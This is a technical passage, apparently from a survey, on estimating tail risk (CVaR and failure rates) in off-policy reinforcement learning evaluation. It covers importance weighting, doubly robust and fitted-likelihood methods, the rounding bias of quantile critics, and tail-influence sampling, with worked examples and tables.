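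For CVaR, the 2022 paper gives a lower bound proportional to (1/α)·√(E[w²]/n), which implies that the number of episodes needed grows as 1/α². The bound cannot hold in every case if its constant does not depend on α. When the two policies are the same, all the weights are 1, and the plug-in CVaR has an error of order 1/√(αn), which is below the bound when α is small. The 1/α² growth does occur if the target policy's worst episodes have nearly all of the large weights. If those episodes have ordinary weights, the variance formula with w_F gives growth of 1/α. An analyst can't tell which case applies from E[w²] alone, and the few logged failures provide little information about w_F.

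The same paper gives two ways to estimate the lower part of the curve. One adds up the weights of the low returns, and the other adds up the weights of the high returns and subtracts the total from 1. They agree when every weight is 1, but not otherwise. In the running example, with a failure rate of 0.5% in all kinds of episode, the standard deviation of the estimated failure rate is 0.7 percentage points for the direct sum and 9.3 for the subtraction, which includes the noise from all 995 successes. The direct sum is clearly better for low returns. The paper recommends subtraction in one sentence for risk-averse measures of reward, but this conflicts with its variance formulas. Subtraction did better in the paper's cliff-walking experiment, where the outcomes were costs and the worst ones were therefore at the upper end.

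### What a model can and cannot remove

A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model that predicts the return distribution. In a one-step problem, the estimated failure rate is the average over the log of

m(x) + w · (failure − m(x, a))

Here "failure" is 1 or 0, m(x, a) is the predicted probability of failure after action a in context x, and m(x) is the average of m(x, a) over the target policy's actions. The estimate starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted data to correct their errors. If the log records the behaviour policy's probabilities and the model is fitted to separate data, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor.

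Huang and colleagues split the variance into parts. A model reduces only the part caused by weighting the predictable differences between actions, not the part caused by random outcomes, which limits its value for rare failures. If every action fails with a probability of 0.5%, a perfect model removes less than 0.5% of the variance. A failure with a weight of 38 still adds 38 × 0.995 to the sum, almost as much as the 38 it would add without a model. The model is much more useful if failures are concentrated in recognisable situations where they are nearly certain.

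In episodes with many steps, the variance of the estimate also depends on when failure becomes inevitable. The 2022 paper derives a minimum variance for unbiased estimators in environments where each state can be reached by only one path, and the doubly robust estimator attains it if the model is perfect. The formula multiplies the randomness at each step by the squared weight of the steps before it. Later action ratios therefore add no noise if chance decides the outcome at the third step, but almost the full product of ratios remains if the outcome is open until the twentieth.

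The guarantees don't reflect these gains. The error bound for the doubly robust curve is

w_max^H · √((72/n) · ln(8√n/δ))

where w_max is now the largest ratio at a single step and H is the number of steps. For the running log, this gives an error of about 30 in a probability. Huang and colleagues describe the bound as conservative, since it allows for the worst possible model, and leave a tighter one as an open problem.

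The experiments were more encouraging. In one-step problems made from two classification data sets, the behaviour policy followed the target policy 10% of the time and otherwise chose at random. On one data set, the doubly robust estimator reached the same error as the weighted estimator with about a tenth of the data. On the other, the model was poor at first, and the doubly robust estimator was worse on small samples. In a cliff-walking task and a diabetes simulator, each with 200 steps, the doubly robust estimator beat the purely weighted ones, although the model alone sometimes did best with very little data. The CVaR tests used tail levels of 50% for the classification data and 25% for the longer tasks, so they provide little evidence about a 1% tail.

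### Learning the distribution from transitions

Trajectory weights depend on every difference between the policies, including differences unrelated to failure. Suppose failures depend only on the last state and action, and both policies reach the last state equally often. Failures observed there can then be reweighted for the target policy using only the final action's ratio, which is at most 1.2. The full trajectory weight still includes the 19 earlier ratios.

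Wu, Uehara and Sun (2023), in *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees*, avoid the product by working backwards from the last step. Their method, fitted likelihood estimation, first fits a model to the final rewards. For each earlier step, it takes logged transitions, draws the target policy's action at each next state, and draws a return for that state and action from the next step's model. It adds the logged reward to each drawn return and fits the current step's model to the sums by maximum likelihood.

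The guarantee uses two main assumptions, coverage and Bellman completeness. Coverage requires a finite constant C such that the model's mean squared error on the target policy's state-action pairs is at most C times its mean squared error on the logged pairs. C is never larger than the largest ratio of visit frequencies, which is related to the coverage coefficient C* for the best policy. In the shortcut example, that ratio is 100. Bellman completeness requires the class of models to contain the exact one-step update of every model in it. For the running log, a class of smooth curves that cannot represent a small spike at return 0 would violate this assumption.

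Wu and colleagues measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. If the class contains M candidate models at each step and the log has n independent transitions, the distance is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

H · √(4CH ln(MH/δ)/n)

The number of transitions needed grows as H³, not exponentially, which is the main advantage over trajectory weights. Converting this distance into a CVaR error for returns between 0 and 1 requires dividing by α, so the number of transitions also grows as 1/α². With H = 20, M = 1,000 and C = 1, guaranteeing an estimate of the 1% CVaR to within 0.5 at 95% confidence takes about 17 billion transitions. For discounted episodes of unlimited length, the paper bounds the Wasserstein distance W1 instead. That error falls roughly as 1/√n, and the CVaR error can be as large as W1/α, so the number of transitions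 again grows as 1/α².

More flexible models can have slower rates. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, train a neural network that takes the quantile level as an input and can therefore output any quantile. Under a similar coverage assumption, they prove that W1 falls approximately as

n^(−β/(2β + d))

where d is the number of inputs and β measures how smooth the true quantile function is. This matches the best rate for estimating the mean alone, so in this sense the whole distribution takes no more data than its average. But W1 averages the errors over all quantile levels, and a 1% CVaR depends on only a hundredth of them. For a fixed CVaR error, the guarantee requires a sample size that grows as (1/α)^(2 + d/β). With four inputs and β = 2, going from a 10% tail to a 1% tail takes 10,000 times as much data.

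The proof also relies on a condition that holds if the density of returns near each quantile stays above a fixed minimum. Returns that record only success or failure have no density, and the density in a thin tail is very low. In the paper's CartPole experiment, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, the distribution error rose as the share of target-policy actions in the data fell from 100% to 40%.

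*Distributional Off-policy Evaluation with Bellman Residual Minimization* (Hong, Qi and Wong, 2024) proves an error bound without Bellman completeness, but assumes that the model class contains the true distribution. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) estimates the joint distribution of several kinds of reward, and bounds a modified Wasserstein distance in terms of both the number of episodes and the number of decisions in each. Longer episodes supply more transitions, but they help estimate the tail only if the additional transitions show how failures arise. If each episode can fail only at its last step, the log has one chance of a failure per episode, however long the episodes are.

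Wu and colleagues tested their method on a 20-step combination lock. One action at each step keeps the agent on a good path, and any other action moves it permanently to a bad one. The final reward is close to 1 on the good path and −1 on the bad one. The data had 10,000 observations of each path at every step, so bad outcomes were common. The table gives the total variation distance between the estimated and true return distributions for the correct action on the good path.

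| Method | Step 19 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted likelihood, mixture of normal distributions | 0.018 | 0.039 |
| Fixed return values with learned probabilities | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| Fitted likelihood, diffusion model | 0.109 | 0.292 |
| Quantile critic with 100 quantiles | 0.167 | 0.603 |

The mixture had an advantage because the true returns were also a mixture of normal distributions, but its error of 0.039 at the first step is still almost four times the probability in a 1% tail. The quantile critic's error more than tripled from the end of the episode to the start, and the paper's guarantees do not cover this critic.

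## Quantile critics: how bootstrapping carries tail error from state to state

A quantile critic passes errors back from the end of an episode to the start, as in the combination lock, and each step can add to them. Some of this error comes from having too few logged failures, and some comes from storing too few quantiles, which more data cannot fix.

### The quantile update

Most quantile critics use a training rule called quantile temporal-difference learning (QTD). With a fixed target policy, the critic needs only the state s as its input. Its m stored values are then θ₁(s), …, θₘ(s), with levels τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m) as before. A transition from s to s′ with reward r supplies m targets, r + γθ₁(s′), …, r + γθₘ(s′). Each stored value then changes as follows, where η is the step size:

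θᵢ(s) ← θᵢ(s) + η · (τᵢ − share of targets below θᵢ(s))

The rule follows from the loss function of quantile regression. For a stored value v and a sampled return Z, the loss is τ(Z − v) if Z is at or above v, and (1 − τ)(v − Z) if Z is below it. Raising v therefore reduces the loss at a rate of τ when Z is above v, and lowering v reduces it at a rate of 1 − τ when Z is below. A gradient step with learning rate η moves v up by ητ in the first case and down by η(1 − τ) in the second. These unequal steps cancel on average when v is at the τ-quantile.

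Each update to a quantile estimate depends only on whether the target is above or below it. A target of −1,000 lowers the 1% quantile estimate by exactly as much as a target just below the estimate. One corrupted record therefore can't distort the estimate much, but it also takes many updates for the critic to reach the level of a severe failure.

A program given all the transition and reward probabilities could skip the small steps and set each θᵢ(s) to the exact τᵢ-quantile of the targets. Repeating this update leads to the quantile fixed point. With only a log, the program can use the observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities, but it then reaches the fixed point of the logged data, not that of the real environment.

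### How far an error can travel

Suppose every stored value at the next states is wrong by at most e. Every target is then wrong by at most γe. Moving each outcome of a distribution by at most γe moves each of its quantiles by at most γe, so the exact update shrinks the largest error from e to at most γe.

Now suppose that each update adds an error of its own, of at most Δ in the worst quantile of any state, because the log contains few visits. At the fixed point of the logged data, the largest error must then satisfy

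e ≤ γe + Δ, and therefore e ≤ Δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a one-step error of 0.02 can become an error of 2. In an undiscounted episode of H steps, a one-step error of Δ can grow to at most HΔ. This bound is tight if, for example, every logged reward is too high by Δ, because the errors add up. The bound can be much larger than the actual error if the worst one-step error occurs in a state that has little effect on the estimate at the start.

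For a quantile critic, though, a rarely visited state can matter a great deal. Suppose the agent enters a hazardous state in 1% of episodes, and all the low returns come from there. The 0.5% quantile at the start is γ times the median at the hazardous state, because half of the visits to that state make up 0.5% of all episodes. If that median is too high by 0.2, the 0.5% quantile at the start is too high by 0.2γ. Even if every return from the hazardous state were too high by 0.2, the mean at the start would rise by only about 0.002γ. A log of 1,000 episodes would contain about ten visits from which to estimate the median.

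*Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) gives the general rule for smooth rewards in a proof. When the next states' stored values change slightly, θᵢ(s) changes by γ times a weighted average of those changes. Each value's weight is its share of the targets' probability density at θᵢ(s). Values that produce no targets near the low quantile do not affect it, however often the agent visits their states.

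### A chain that erases its failures

In an episode of up to 50 steps, each step has a 0.5% chance of ending the episode in failure. The undiscounted return is 0 for a failure and 1 for getting through all 50 steps. The probability of success is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. So about 22% of episodes fail, and the 1% and 10% CVaR are both 0.

A critic with 50 quantiles has levels of 1%, 3%, and so on up to 99%. At the last step, 0.5% of the targets are 0 and the rest are 1. The exact 1% quantile is 1, so all 50 stored values are 1. At the step before, the critic combines a 0.5% chance of immediate failure with a next state whose stored values are all 1, so again only 0.5% of the targets are 0 and all the stored values are 1. The true probability of failing within the last three steps is 1.5%, which should set the 1% quantile to 0. But the risks never accumulate, because each step's stored values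 omit its risk before they are used to compute targets for the step before. At the start, the critic's estimated failure rate is 0 and its estimated CVaR is 1 at every tail level.

This is the fixed point for the exact probabilities, so more data cannot correct it. QTD converges to the same fixed point. At the last step, the 1% quantile moves up by 0.01η in 99.5% of updates and down by 0.99η in 0.5% of them. On average it rises by 0.005η per update until it reaches 1.

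Fifty quantiles are enough to describe the right answer, since 11 zeros and 39 ones would give a failure rate of 22%. If the entire 22% risk fell on a single step, the critic would store 11 zeros there and carry them back to the start unchanged. The trouble is the repeated rounding. If the next state has k zeros among its m stored values and the current step fails with probability p, the share of zero targets is p + (1 − p)k/m. The number of stored zeros becomes

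k + p(m − k), rounded to the nearest whole number

With m = 50 and p = 0.5%, each step should add a quarter of a quantile, which the critic rounds down to zero. The table repeats the calculation for larger values of m.

| Number of quantiles | Lowest level | Estimated failure rate at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0% |
| 99 | 0.51% | 0% |
| 150 | 0.33% | 33% |
| 200 | 0.25% | 25% |
| 250 | 0.20% | 20% |
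| 1,000 | 0.05% | 22% |

With 150 quantiles, each step should add at most three quarters of a quantile's worth of failure probability but adds a whole quantile's worth, so the estimated total failure probability is too high. The estimate retains failures only if the lowest quantile level is below the failure probability of a single step, and estimating the total accurately takes many more quantiles than meeting that condition does. A designer who checks only that the lowest level is below the tail level of interest can miss this problem.

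Placing extra quantile levels in the tail only partly corrects the error. If each stored value covers 0.5% of probability up to the 5% level and 2% above it, the estimated failure rate rises to 5% and stops, because each further step adds less than half of the next 2% slice. The estimated 1% CVaR is then correct in this chain, but the estimated 10% CVaR is 0.5 instead of 0.

A critic with fixed return values and learned probabilities avoids the rounding here. With fixed values of 0 and 1, its update replaces the next step's failure probability q with p + (1 − p)q, which gives exactly 22% at the start. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the update with fixed return values is linear in the stored probabilities, whereas quantiles depend nonlinearly on the distribution. The fixed-value critic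 therefore keeps small probabilities instead of rounding them away.

That critic has a different problem when discounted returns fall between its fixed values. The usual remedy splits the probability between the two neighbouring values so that the mean stays the same, but this widens the distribution. Suppose the chain has no failures and γ = 0.99. A return of 1 becomes 0.99 one step earlier, and a critic with only the values 0 and 1 represents this as a 99% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of 0. After 50 such updates, it gives a return of 0 a probability of 39%, although every episode has a discounted return of 0.61. Using 101 evenly spaced values reduces the false spread to a standard deviation of at most 0.03. The quantile critic makes no error in this case.

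### When one failure flips the lowest quantile

Suppose that, instead of the exact probabilities used above, the critic learns from a log containing 50 independent visits to each step of the original chain. The probability of at least one failure in the 50 visits to the last step is 22%. If there is exactly one, 2% of the targets are 0, and the lowest stored value drops from 1 to 0. That value represents 2% of probability, four times the true risk of that step. The error passes back to the start without shrinking, because a next state with one of its 50 stored values at 0 makes 2% of the targets 0, even where the log contains no failures.

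Such a log contains 12 or 13 failures on average over all 50 steps, and nearly every one adds a zero. The estimated failure rate at the start averages about 25%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, which is reasonably close to the true 22%. With 5,000 visits per step, the observed failure rate is close to 0.5% at every step, no step reaches the 1% level, and almost every log gives an estimate of 0. More data therefore makes this critic worse, because sampling noise had been masking its bias. A critic with 1,000 quantiles estimates about 22% in both cases, and its standard deviation falls from about 6 percentage points to 0.6 with more data.

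*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) separates the error in estimates of the mean return into fixed-point error, which is the difference between the critic's fixed point and the truth, and finite-sample error, which is the difference between the current estimate and the fixed point. In the chain with 50 visits per step, the two errors have opposite signs and roughly cancel. Agreement between a critic's estimate and the observed failure rate is therefore weak evidence that the critic has enough quantiles.

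In the running log of 1,000 episodes, the critic's estimate also depends on when the failures happened. If all five happened at the same step, a critic with 400 quantiles stores two zeros there, and its estimated 1% CVaR is 0.5, the same as the plug-in estimate. If they happened at five different steps, each step has a failure rate of about 0.1% and should add 0.4 of a quantile at zero. The critic rounds each 0.4 down to 0, so its estimated CVaR is 1.

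### Convergence and fixed-point bias

Rowland and colleagues prove that QTD converges to a quantile fixed point with probability 1. Their main theorem covers a tabular critic, a fixed policy, and a new sampled transition for every state at every update. The rewards need only a finite mean, not a finite variance, because no single update can move a stored value by more than the step size. The step sizes must sum to infinity and shrink faster than 1/ln(k), where k counts the updates.

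The key step in the proof concerns the stored value furthest from the fixed point. All the other errors are at most as large, and the exact update multiplies them by γ, so the average update must move the furthest value closer to the fixed point. This argument does not show how fast the value moves.

The fixed point need not be unique. If the chain's critic has exactly 100 quantiles, its lowest level equals the 0.5% failure probability, and any number from 0 to 1 is a valid 0.5% quantile at the last step. Rowland and colleagues simulate a similar case with two states, in which the stored values moved randomly within a region instead of converging. They also sketch an extension to updating one state at a time, using transitions from a stored data set. On a fixed log, such training could at best reach the fixed point of the logged data, so training longer would not make up for failures missing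 from the log.

The same paper limits the bias of the fixed point. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, then at every state

W1(fixed point, true distribution) ≤ R / (2m(1 − γ))

Replacing a distribution by its m quantiles introduces an error of at most R/(2m) in the Wasserstein distance W1. The critic adds this error at every update, and the geometric series that turned Δ into Δ/(1 − γ) bounds the total by R/(2m(1 − γ)). For an undiscounted episode of H steps, the same argument gives a bound of HR/(2m), or 0.5 for the chain with 50 quantiles. The actual distance is 0.22. Because the error in CVaR can be as large as W1/α, guaranteeing a bias of at most 0.5 in the 1% CVaR takes 5,000 quantiles in that chain.

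The bound is tighter if rewards and transitions are random only in the first k steps. It is then multiplied by 1 − γᵏ, because a quantile critic backs up deterministic outcomes without error. For γ = 0.99 and k = 1, the bound is a hundred times smaller. This fits the comparison between a single step with a 22% risk and 50 steps with a 0.5% risk each.

W1 shrinks as m grows, but the error at the worst level generally does not, and Rowland and colleagues give this as their reason for not using the worst-level error. With success/failure returns, for example, a critic might put the failure rate at 22.0% when the true rate is 22.2%. W1 is then only 0.002, but the quantiles between those two levels are wrong by 1.

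The bias can also make the tail look much too bad or too good. In one of the paper's examples, an environment has two states, with rewards of 2 and −1, and γ = 0.9. A critic with two quantiles assigns a probability of one half to a return of 20, the highest possible, although the agent almost surely never achieves it. Each update computes the upper stored value from its own previous value, as if the agent stayed in the better state forever, and part of the error then spreads to the other stored values.

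The lower tail has a mirror image of this problem. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step it waits and then has a 60% chance of waiting again, with γ = 0.9. The lowest of the critic's m stored values, θ₁, produces a target of −1 + 0.9θ₁ with probability 0.6/m. This exceeds the lowest quantile level, 0.5/m, so the fixed point must satisfy θ₁ = −1 + 0.9θ₁, which gives θ₁ = −10, the return from waiting forever. With 50 quantiles, the lowest level is 1%, and the true 1% quantile is about −6.5.

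Quantile critics can still estimate the mean better than ordinary critics. Rowland, Tang and their co-authors compared QTD with 128 quantiles to classical temporal-difference learning in nine small environments. After 1,000 updates, QTD had lower error where rewards had heavy tails and where only the transitions were random, but the classical method was far better in a fully deterministic environment. The comparison used the average of all 128 quantiles, so errors in the lowest one or two had little effect on the results.

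### How sampling error depends on the number of quantiles

Three papers from 2026 measure how far an estimate is from the quantile fixed point. All three assume a generative model, an idealised data source that supplies unlimited independent samples for any state or state-action pair.

Cheng, Peng and Zhang's July paper studies an estimator that draws n samples for each state-action pair, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and computes the fixed point. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any stored value is at most

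K · √(m ln(6Sm/δ) / n)

where S is the number of states and K depends on the environment but not on m or n. The factor √m comes from the thinness of the tail. The share of samples below the quantile of level τ varies by about √(τ/n). Near the bottom of the distribution, moving the quantile by a distance u may change that share by as little as cτu, where c is another constant of the environment. Dividing the error in the share by cτ gives an error of about 1/(c√(τn)) in the quantile. For the lowest level, τ = 1/(2m), this is √(2m/n)/c. With 1,000 samples and 50 quantiles, only about ten samples lie below the lowest quantile.

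Cheng and colleagues bound the bias separately in the July paper. Their bound is the largest change in the true quantile function between any two levels 1/(2m) apart, divided by 1 − γ. For smooth returns, the bound goes to zero as m grows. For success/failure returns, it doesn't shrink, because the quantile function jumps from 0 to 1.

They also prove that the stored values have a joint normal distribution in large samples, and that no other regular estimator has a smaller variance. In principle, this gives a standard error for an average of the lowest quantiles, and so for CVaR, but the formula requires the density of rewards at particular points, which is hard to estimate from few tail samples. For averages of smooth functions of the return, their bound on the error of the normal approximation is proportional to m^(13/4)/n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. With 50 quantiles and a constant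 of 1, the bound falls below 1 only after about 10²² samples per state-action pair, so the theory does not guarantee the approximation at any realistic sample size.

In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze QTD itself, which uses each sample only once. After T updates of every state, with well-chosen step sizes that shrink as 1/t, the largest error is of order √(m/T), up to logarithmic factors. This matches the July result's dependence on m and the amount of data. With a constant step size η, the effect of the critic's starting values fades, but its estimates keep fluctuating by an amount of order √η.

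If a quantile estimate is off by a distance u, the average update may pull it back by only ηcτ(1 − τ)u, while the random part of each update has a variance of about η²τ(1 − τ). In that case, the factor τ(1 − τ) cancels when we compute the variance of the estimate's fluctuations, which is roughly η/(2c) at every level. An extreme quantile therefore fluctuates about as much as the median, even though few targets fall below it, but it recovers from errors more slowly. At the 1% level, τ(1 − τ) is about 25 times smaller than at the median, so a 1% quantile can take about 25 times as long to recover from a bad starting value.

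The theorem guarantees only very slow convergence. The starting error shrinks at a rate of c(1 − γ)/(4m) per unit of accumulated step size, and c is by definition at most 0.01 when γ = 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1. With 50 quantiles, it would take about two million updates of every state to cut the starting error to about a third, even with a step size of 1, the largest the theorem allows.

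Cheng and colleagues tested the predicted rates in a very simple environment with one state, uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 0.5. They ran QTD 200 times for 100,000 updates, and the squared error fell at almost exactly the predicted rate. The critic had seven quantiles, the lowest at the 7% level, and nothing in the environment resembled a rare failure.

### When extra quantiles cost nothing

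In their November paper, Cheng and Zhang show that the factor √m is unnecessary for the July paper's estimator if the density of rewards stays above some positive minimum everywhere from 0 to 1. The largest error is then at most K · √(ln(4S/δ)/n) for all numbers of quantiles at once.

The proof separates errors in the rewards from errors in the transition probabilities. Because the minimum density is positive, a small error in the reward distribution shifts the reward quantiles, and therefore the targets, only slightly. For the transitions, the proof uses relative errors. If every estimated transition probability is within 10% of its true value, the share of targets below any given point is also within 10% of its true value. At the 1% quantile, that share is between 0.9% and 1.1%. The absolute error in the share therefore shrinks as the tail gets thinner, which removes the dependence on m.

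However, relative errors are largest for rare transitions. If a state leads to failure with a probability of 0.5%, 1,000 samples contain about five failures, and the relative error is typically 45%. Adding quantiles does not worsen the bound, but rare failures still require many samples. The theorem's statement leaves this dependence implicit in the constant K, which grows as 1/p* in the proof, where p* is the smallest positive transition probability in the environment.

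Another theorem in the paper shows p* openly. It bounds the worst quantile error when reward densities fall to zero at the ends of their range, using the quantity

h = (16/p*) · √(ln(4S/δ)/n)

which the theorem caps at 1. The bound says nothing useful until h is well below 1. With p* = 0.5%, 50 states and 95% confidence, h falls below 1 only after about 85 million samples for each state-action pair.

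With such vanishing densities, how much extra quantiles loosen the error bound depends on how the error is measured. The Wasserstein distance W_p raises the error at each quantile level to the power p, averages over the levels and takes the p-th root. A higher p gives more weight to the largest errors, and p = ∞ counts only the largest. For p up to 2, Cheng and Zhang still get a bound of order 1/√n, regardless of the number of quantiles m. Above 2, the bound grows as m^(1/2 − 1/p), so going from 50 to 5,000 quantiles multiplies it by 3.2 for p = 4 and by 10 for p = ∞. For every finite p above 2, they also have a bound that doesn't grow with m, but it falls more slowly with n, as n^(−1/p).

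This growth is unavoidable in general. Cheng and Zhang construct a two-state environment in which even the best estimator's large-sample error grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for a sequence of values of m. The reward density in their example is nearly zero on infinitely many intervals approaching 0. Estimation may be much easier with ordinary rewards.

The result for p = 2 gives a bound on the error in CVaR. The average error over the lowest fraction α of levels is at most the root-mean-square error over those levels, which is at most W₂/√α. Since W₂ is of order 1/√n, the sampling error in CVaR is of order 1/√(αn), whatever the number of quantiles. The effective sample size is again αn, but n now counts samples for each state-action pair. For smooth rewards, then, adding quantiles can reduce the bias without increasing the sampling error in CVaR by much.

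### Uneven logs and neural critics

A typical log with a few failures meets none of the main assumptions behind the 2026 results for quantile critics. The results require rewards with a continuous density that is positive everywhere inside their range, which excludes rewards that record only success or failure. They also require samples for every state and, for the two fixed-point estimators, the same number of samples for every action, but an operator's log has thousands of visits to routine situations and perhaps three to a dangerous one. The results apply only to evaluating a fixed policy, so they do not cover the errors that arise when a learner picks the action with the best estimate.

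The fixed-point bias occurs with any log, because sampling does not cause it. A critic that would erase a 0.5% failure with perfect data will not recover it from uneven data. The bound Δ/(1 − γ) also holds for a critic that stores separate values for every state and action, but Δ is now the error at the worst-covered state-action pair that the target policy can reach. If that pair has three visits with three different returns, the lowest 17 of its 50 stored values all equal the lowest of the three returns. A pair with no visits keeps its initial values.

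For smooth rewards, replacing n in the theorems with the smallest number of visits to any relevant pair gives a sensible guide to the order of magnitude, but these papers do not prove that the substitution is valid. Transitions from the same episode are not independent samples, and the operator may have changed the behaviour policy after seeing earlier failures.

*Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (Peng and Zhang, 2026) uses a setting closer to real data. The data come from a single continuous run of the policy, so some states can appear much more often than others, and success/failure rewards are allowed. The critic keeps the whole distribution. Each update mixes a small share of the new targets into the old distribution, so a failure that occurs 0.5% of the time keeps its 0.5% weight, and the chain's rounding problem does not arise. However, the list of stored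 returns grows with training.

Peng and Zhang prove that large-sample confidence intervals for CVaR and for quantiles are valid in this setting. To compute the intervals, they run extra copies of the critic in which each step size is randomly doubled or set to zero, and measure how much the copies differ. If the run contains no failures, the intervals reflect no uncertainty about them, as with resampling a log. The proof also assumes that the run follows the policy being evaluated and keeps returning to every state, so it does not apply to another policy's log.

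With a neural network, even the propagation argument needs an extra condition. The network shares parameters across states, so an update for one state also changes the predictions for others, and fitting the network to its targets can increase the worst error. The bound Δ/(1 − γ) still holds if Δ includes the worst fitting error at any state and quantile, but a low average training loss does not guarantee that this error is small. Rowland and colleagues leave convergence with function approximation, which includes neural networks, to future work, and the three 2026 papers on quantile critics also assume separate values for each state.

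Supplying these missing proofs would not restore the erased failures. A network that fits its targets perfectly has the same fixed point as a table, so with 50 quantiles it would also estimate a failure rate of zero for the chain.

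## Which transitions decide the CVaR error: Tail-Influence Sampling

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each state-action pair contributes to the error in the final CVaR, which the bound Δ/(1 − γ) does not show. The paper uses these contributions to decide where to collect new data in a simulator, but they also show which thinly sampled pairs dominate the error of an estimate from a fixed log.

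Their critic stores probabilities for fixed return values, so it avoids the rounding that biases a quantile critic. The fixed values have to include every partial return as well as every possible total. With only the values 0, 1 and 2, the critic spreads the total of two certain rewards of 0.5 over all three values, which gives a 10% CVaR of 0 instead of 1.

### The influence of one transition

If q is the α-quantile of the return Z, CVaR equals q − E[(q − Z)⁺]/α, where E[(q − Z)⁺] is the expected shortfall below q. As long as small errors leave q unchanged, the error in CVaR is the error in this shortfall divided by −α. We can compute the shortfall backwards from the end of the episode. After a reward R, the return still needed to reach q is q − R, and the expected shortfall from there depends on the next state, the number of steps left and this remaining threshold.

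A second pass, forwards from the start, finds how much a small error at each state, step and remaining threshold would change the shortfall at the start. Multiplying a transition's deviation from its pair's average by these weights and by −1/α gives its influence φ on the CVaR, summed over every place where the critic uses the pair. If σ² is the variance of φ for a pair with n observations, then in large samples

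variance of the estimated CVaR ≈ sum over pairs of σ²/n

We have to sum over places before taking the variance, because one observation changes the estimate at all of them at once. Suppose an episode has two steps, and each gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. For α = 60%, the variance of φ is 25/36. Adding separate variances for the two steps gives only half that.

### The five failures, pair by pair

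Suppose each episode in the running log has two steps. The first leads to either a hazardous or a routine state, and the second ends in success or failure. Ten of the 1,000 episodes enter the hazardous state, and four of those fail. The fifth failure comes from the routine state. Each state has one action, so there are three state-action pairs.

| Pair | Observations n | σ | σ²/n | Share of variance |
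|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 3.97 | 0.0158 | 32% |
| Hazardous state | 10 | 0.49 | 0.0240 | 48% |
| Routine state | 990 | 3.14 | 0.0100 | 20% |

For the hazardous state, σ is the 1% chance of getting there, times the standard deviation of a 40% failure risk, divided by α: 0.01 × √(0.4 × 0.6) / 0.01 = 0.49. This is the smallest σ of the three, but the state accounts for almost half of the variance because it has only ten observations. Ten more observations of that state would reduce the total variance by 24%. The same reduction would take about 320 more whole episodes.

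The total is 0.0498, which gives a standard deviation of 0.22, exactly the same as for the plug-in estimate. The standard deviation falls to 0.18 if the policy itself chooses to enter the hazardous state with a known probability of 1%, because the start then contributes no error. *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2020) similarly finds that averaging whole episodes is an inefficient way to estimate the mean return, even when the target policy produced the log.

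Now suppose a target policy enters the hazardous state in 2% of episodes. That doubles the state's σ and quadruples its contribution to the variance, to 91% of the total. The log hasn't changed, but its ten observations of the hazardous state now determine nearly all of the error.

### The best accuracy for given counts

Bourigault and colleagues prove that no regular estimator has a smaller large-sample variance for given sample shares. An estimator is regular if the distribution of its error stays the same under changes to the environment that are too small for the data to detect reliably.

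The proof looks for the change that is hardest to detect relative to its effect on CVaR. Suppose the probability of each outcome at a pair changes by a small relative amount s, which averages zero over the outcomes. The resulting change in CVaR is the sum over pairs of E[φs]. The data's ability to detect the change depends on the sum of n·E[s²], because pairs with more observations provide more evidence. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

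(sum of E[φs])² ≤ (sum of σ²/n) × (sum of n·E[s²])

The two sides are equal when s is proportional to φ/n, so the worst change is largest for influential transitions at pairs with few samples. An estimator's accuracy is limited by how well the data can rule out that change, so its variance is at least the sum of σ²/n. The estimate computed from the observed frequencies attains this bound.

*Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) derived the large-sample error of an estimated return distribution and of many quantities computed from it. Cheng and colleagues proved a similar efficiency result for quantiles. Tail-Influence Sampling adds a separate, computable score for every pair.

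### What changes with a real log

The theorem assumes a number of independent observations for each pair, fixed in advance. In a log, the counts are random, and the outcome of one step determines which pair comes next. These differences may matter less than they seem to. Yin and Wang prove that the same sum applies to the mean return when the data are logged episodes from another policy, with expected visits replacing fixed counts. For CVaR, Peng and Zhang's covariance formula leads to a sum of the same form when the data come from a single continuous run of the target policy. The formula weights one-step errors by how often the run visits each state.

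However, these are large-sample results. One of Yin and Wang's conditions is n > 16 ln(n)/d, where n is the number of episodes and d is the visit probability of the rarest pair. With d = 1%, as for the hazardous state, this requires about 15,400 episodes.

A more basic difficulty is that σ must be estimated from the same log. If only three episodes had entered the hazardous state, there would be a 22% chance that none of them failed. The estimated σ would then be 0, and the formula would attribute no error to the state that matters most. For a pair with no observations, σ cannot be estimated. Yin and Wang's estimator sets the estimated return after such a pair to zero, which in the running example means certain failure. An analyst should therefore recompute the formula with the highest failure rates consistent with the counts, and treat unvisited pairs as a separate problem.

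### Equal visits, unequal influence

Visit counts and reward variances are not enough to identify the important pairs. In an example from Bourigault and colleagues, a policy chooses among ten actions with equal probability and the episode then ends. The first action gives a reward of 0 with probability 10% and 5/9 otherwise. Each of the other nine gives 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. All ten have a mean reward of 1/2 and a variance of 1/36.

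At α = 10%, the low quantile is 1/3. Only the first action can produce a return below it, so it has all of the influence on the CVaR. Equal sampling takes 90% of its observations from actions that contribute nothing to the error, and its large-sample variance is ten times the lowest achievable. Even with 100 observations of each action, the CVaR estimate depends on about ten zeros from the first action.

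### When CVaR moves with the mean

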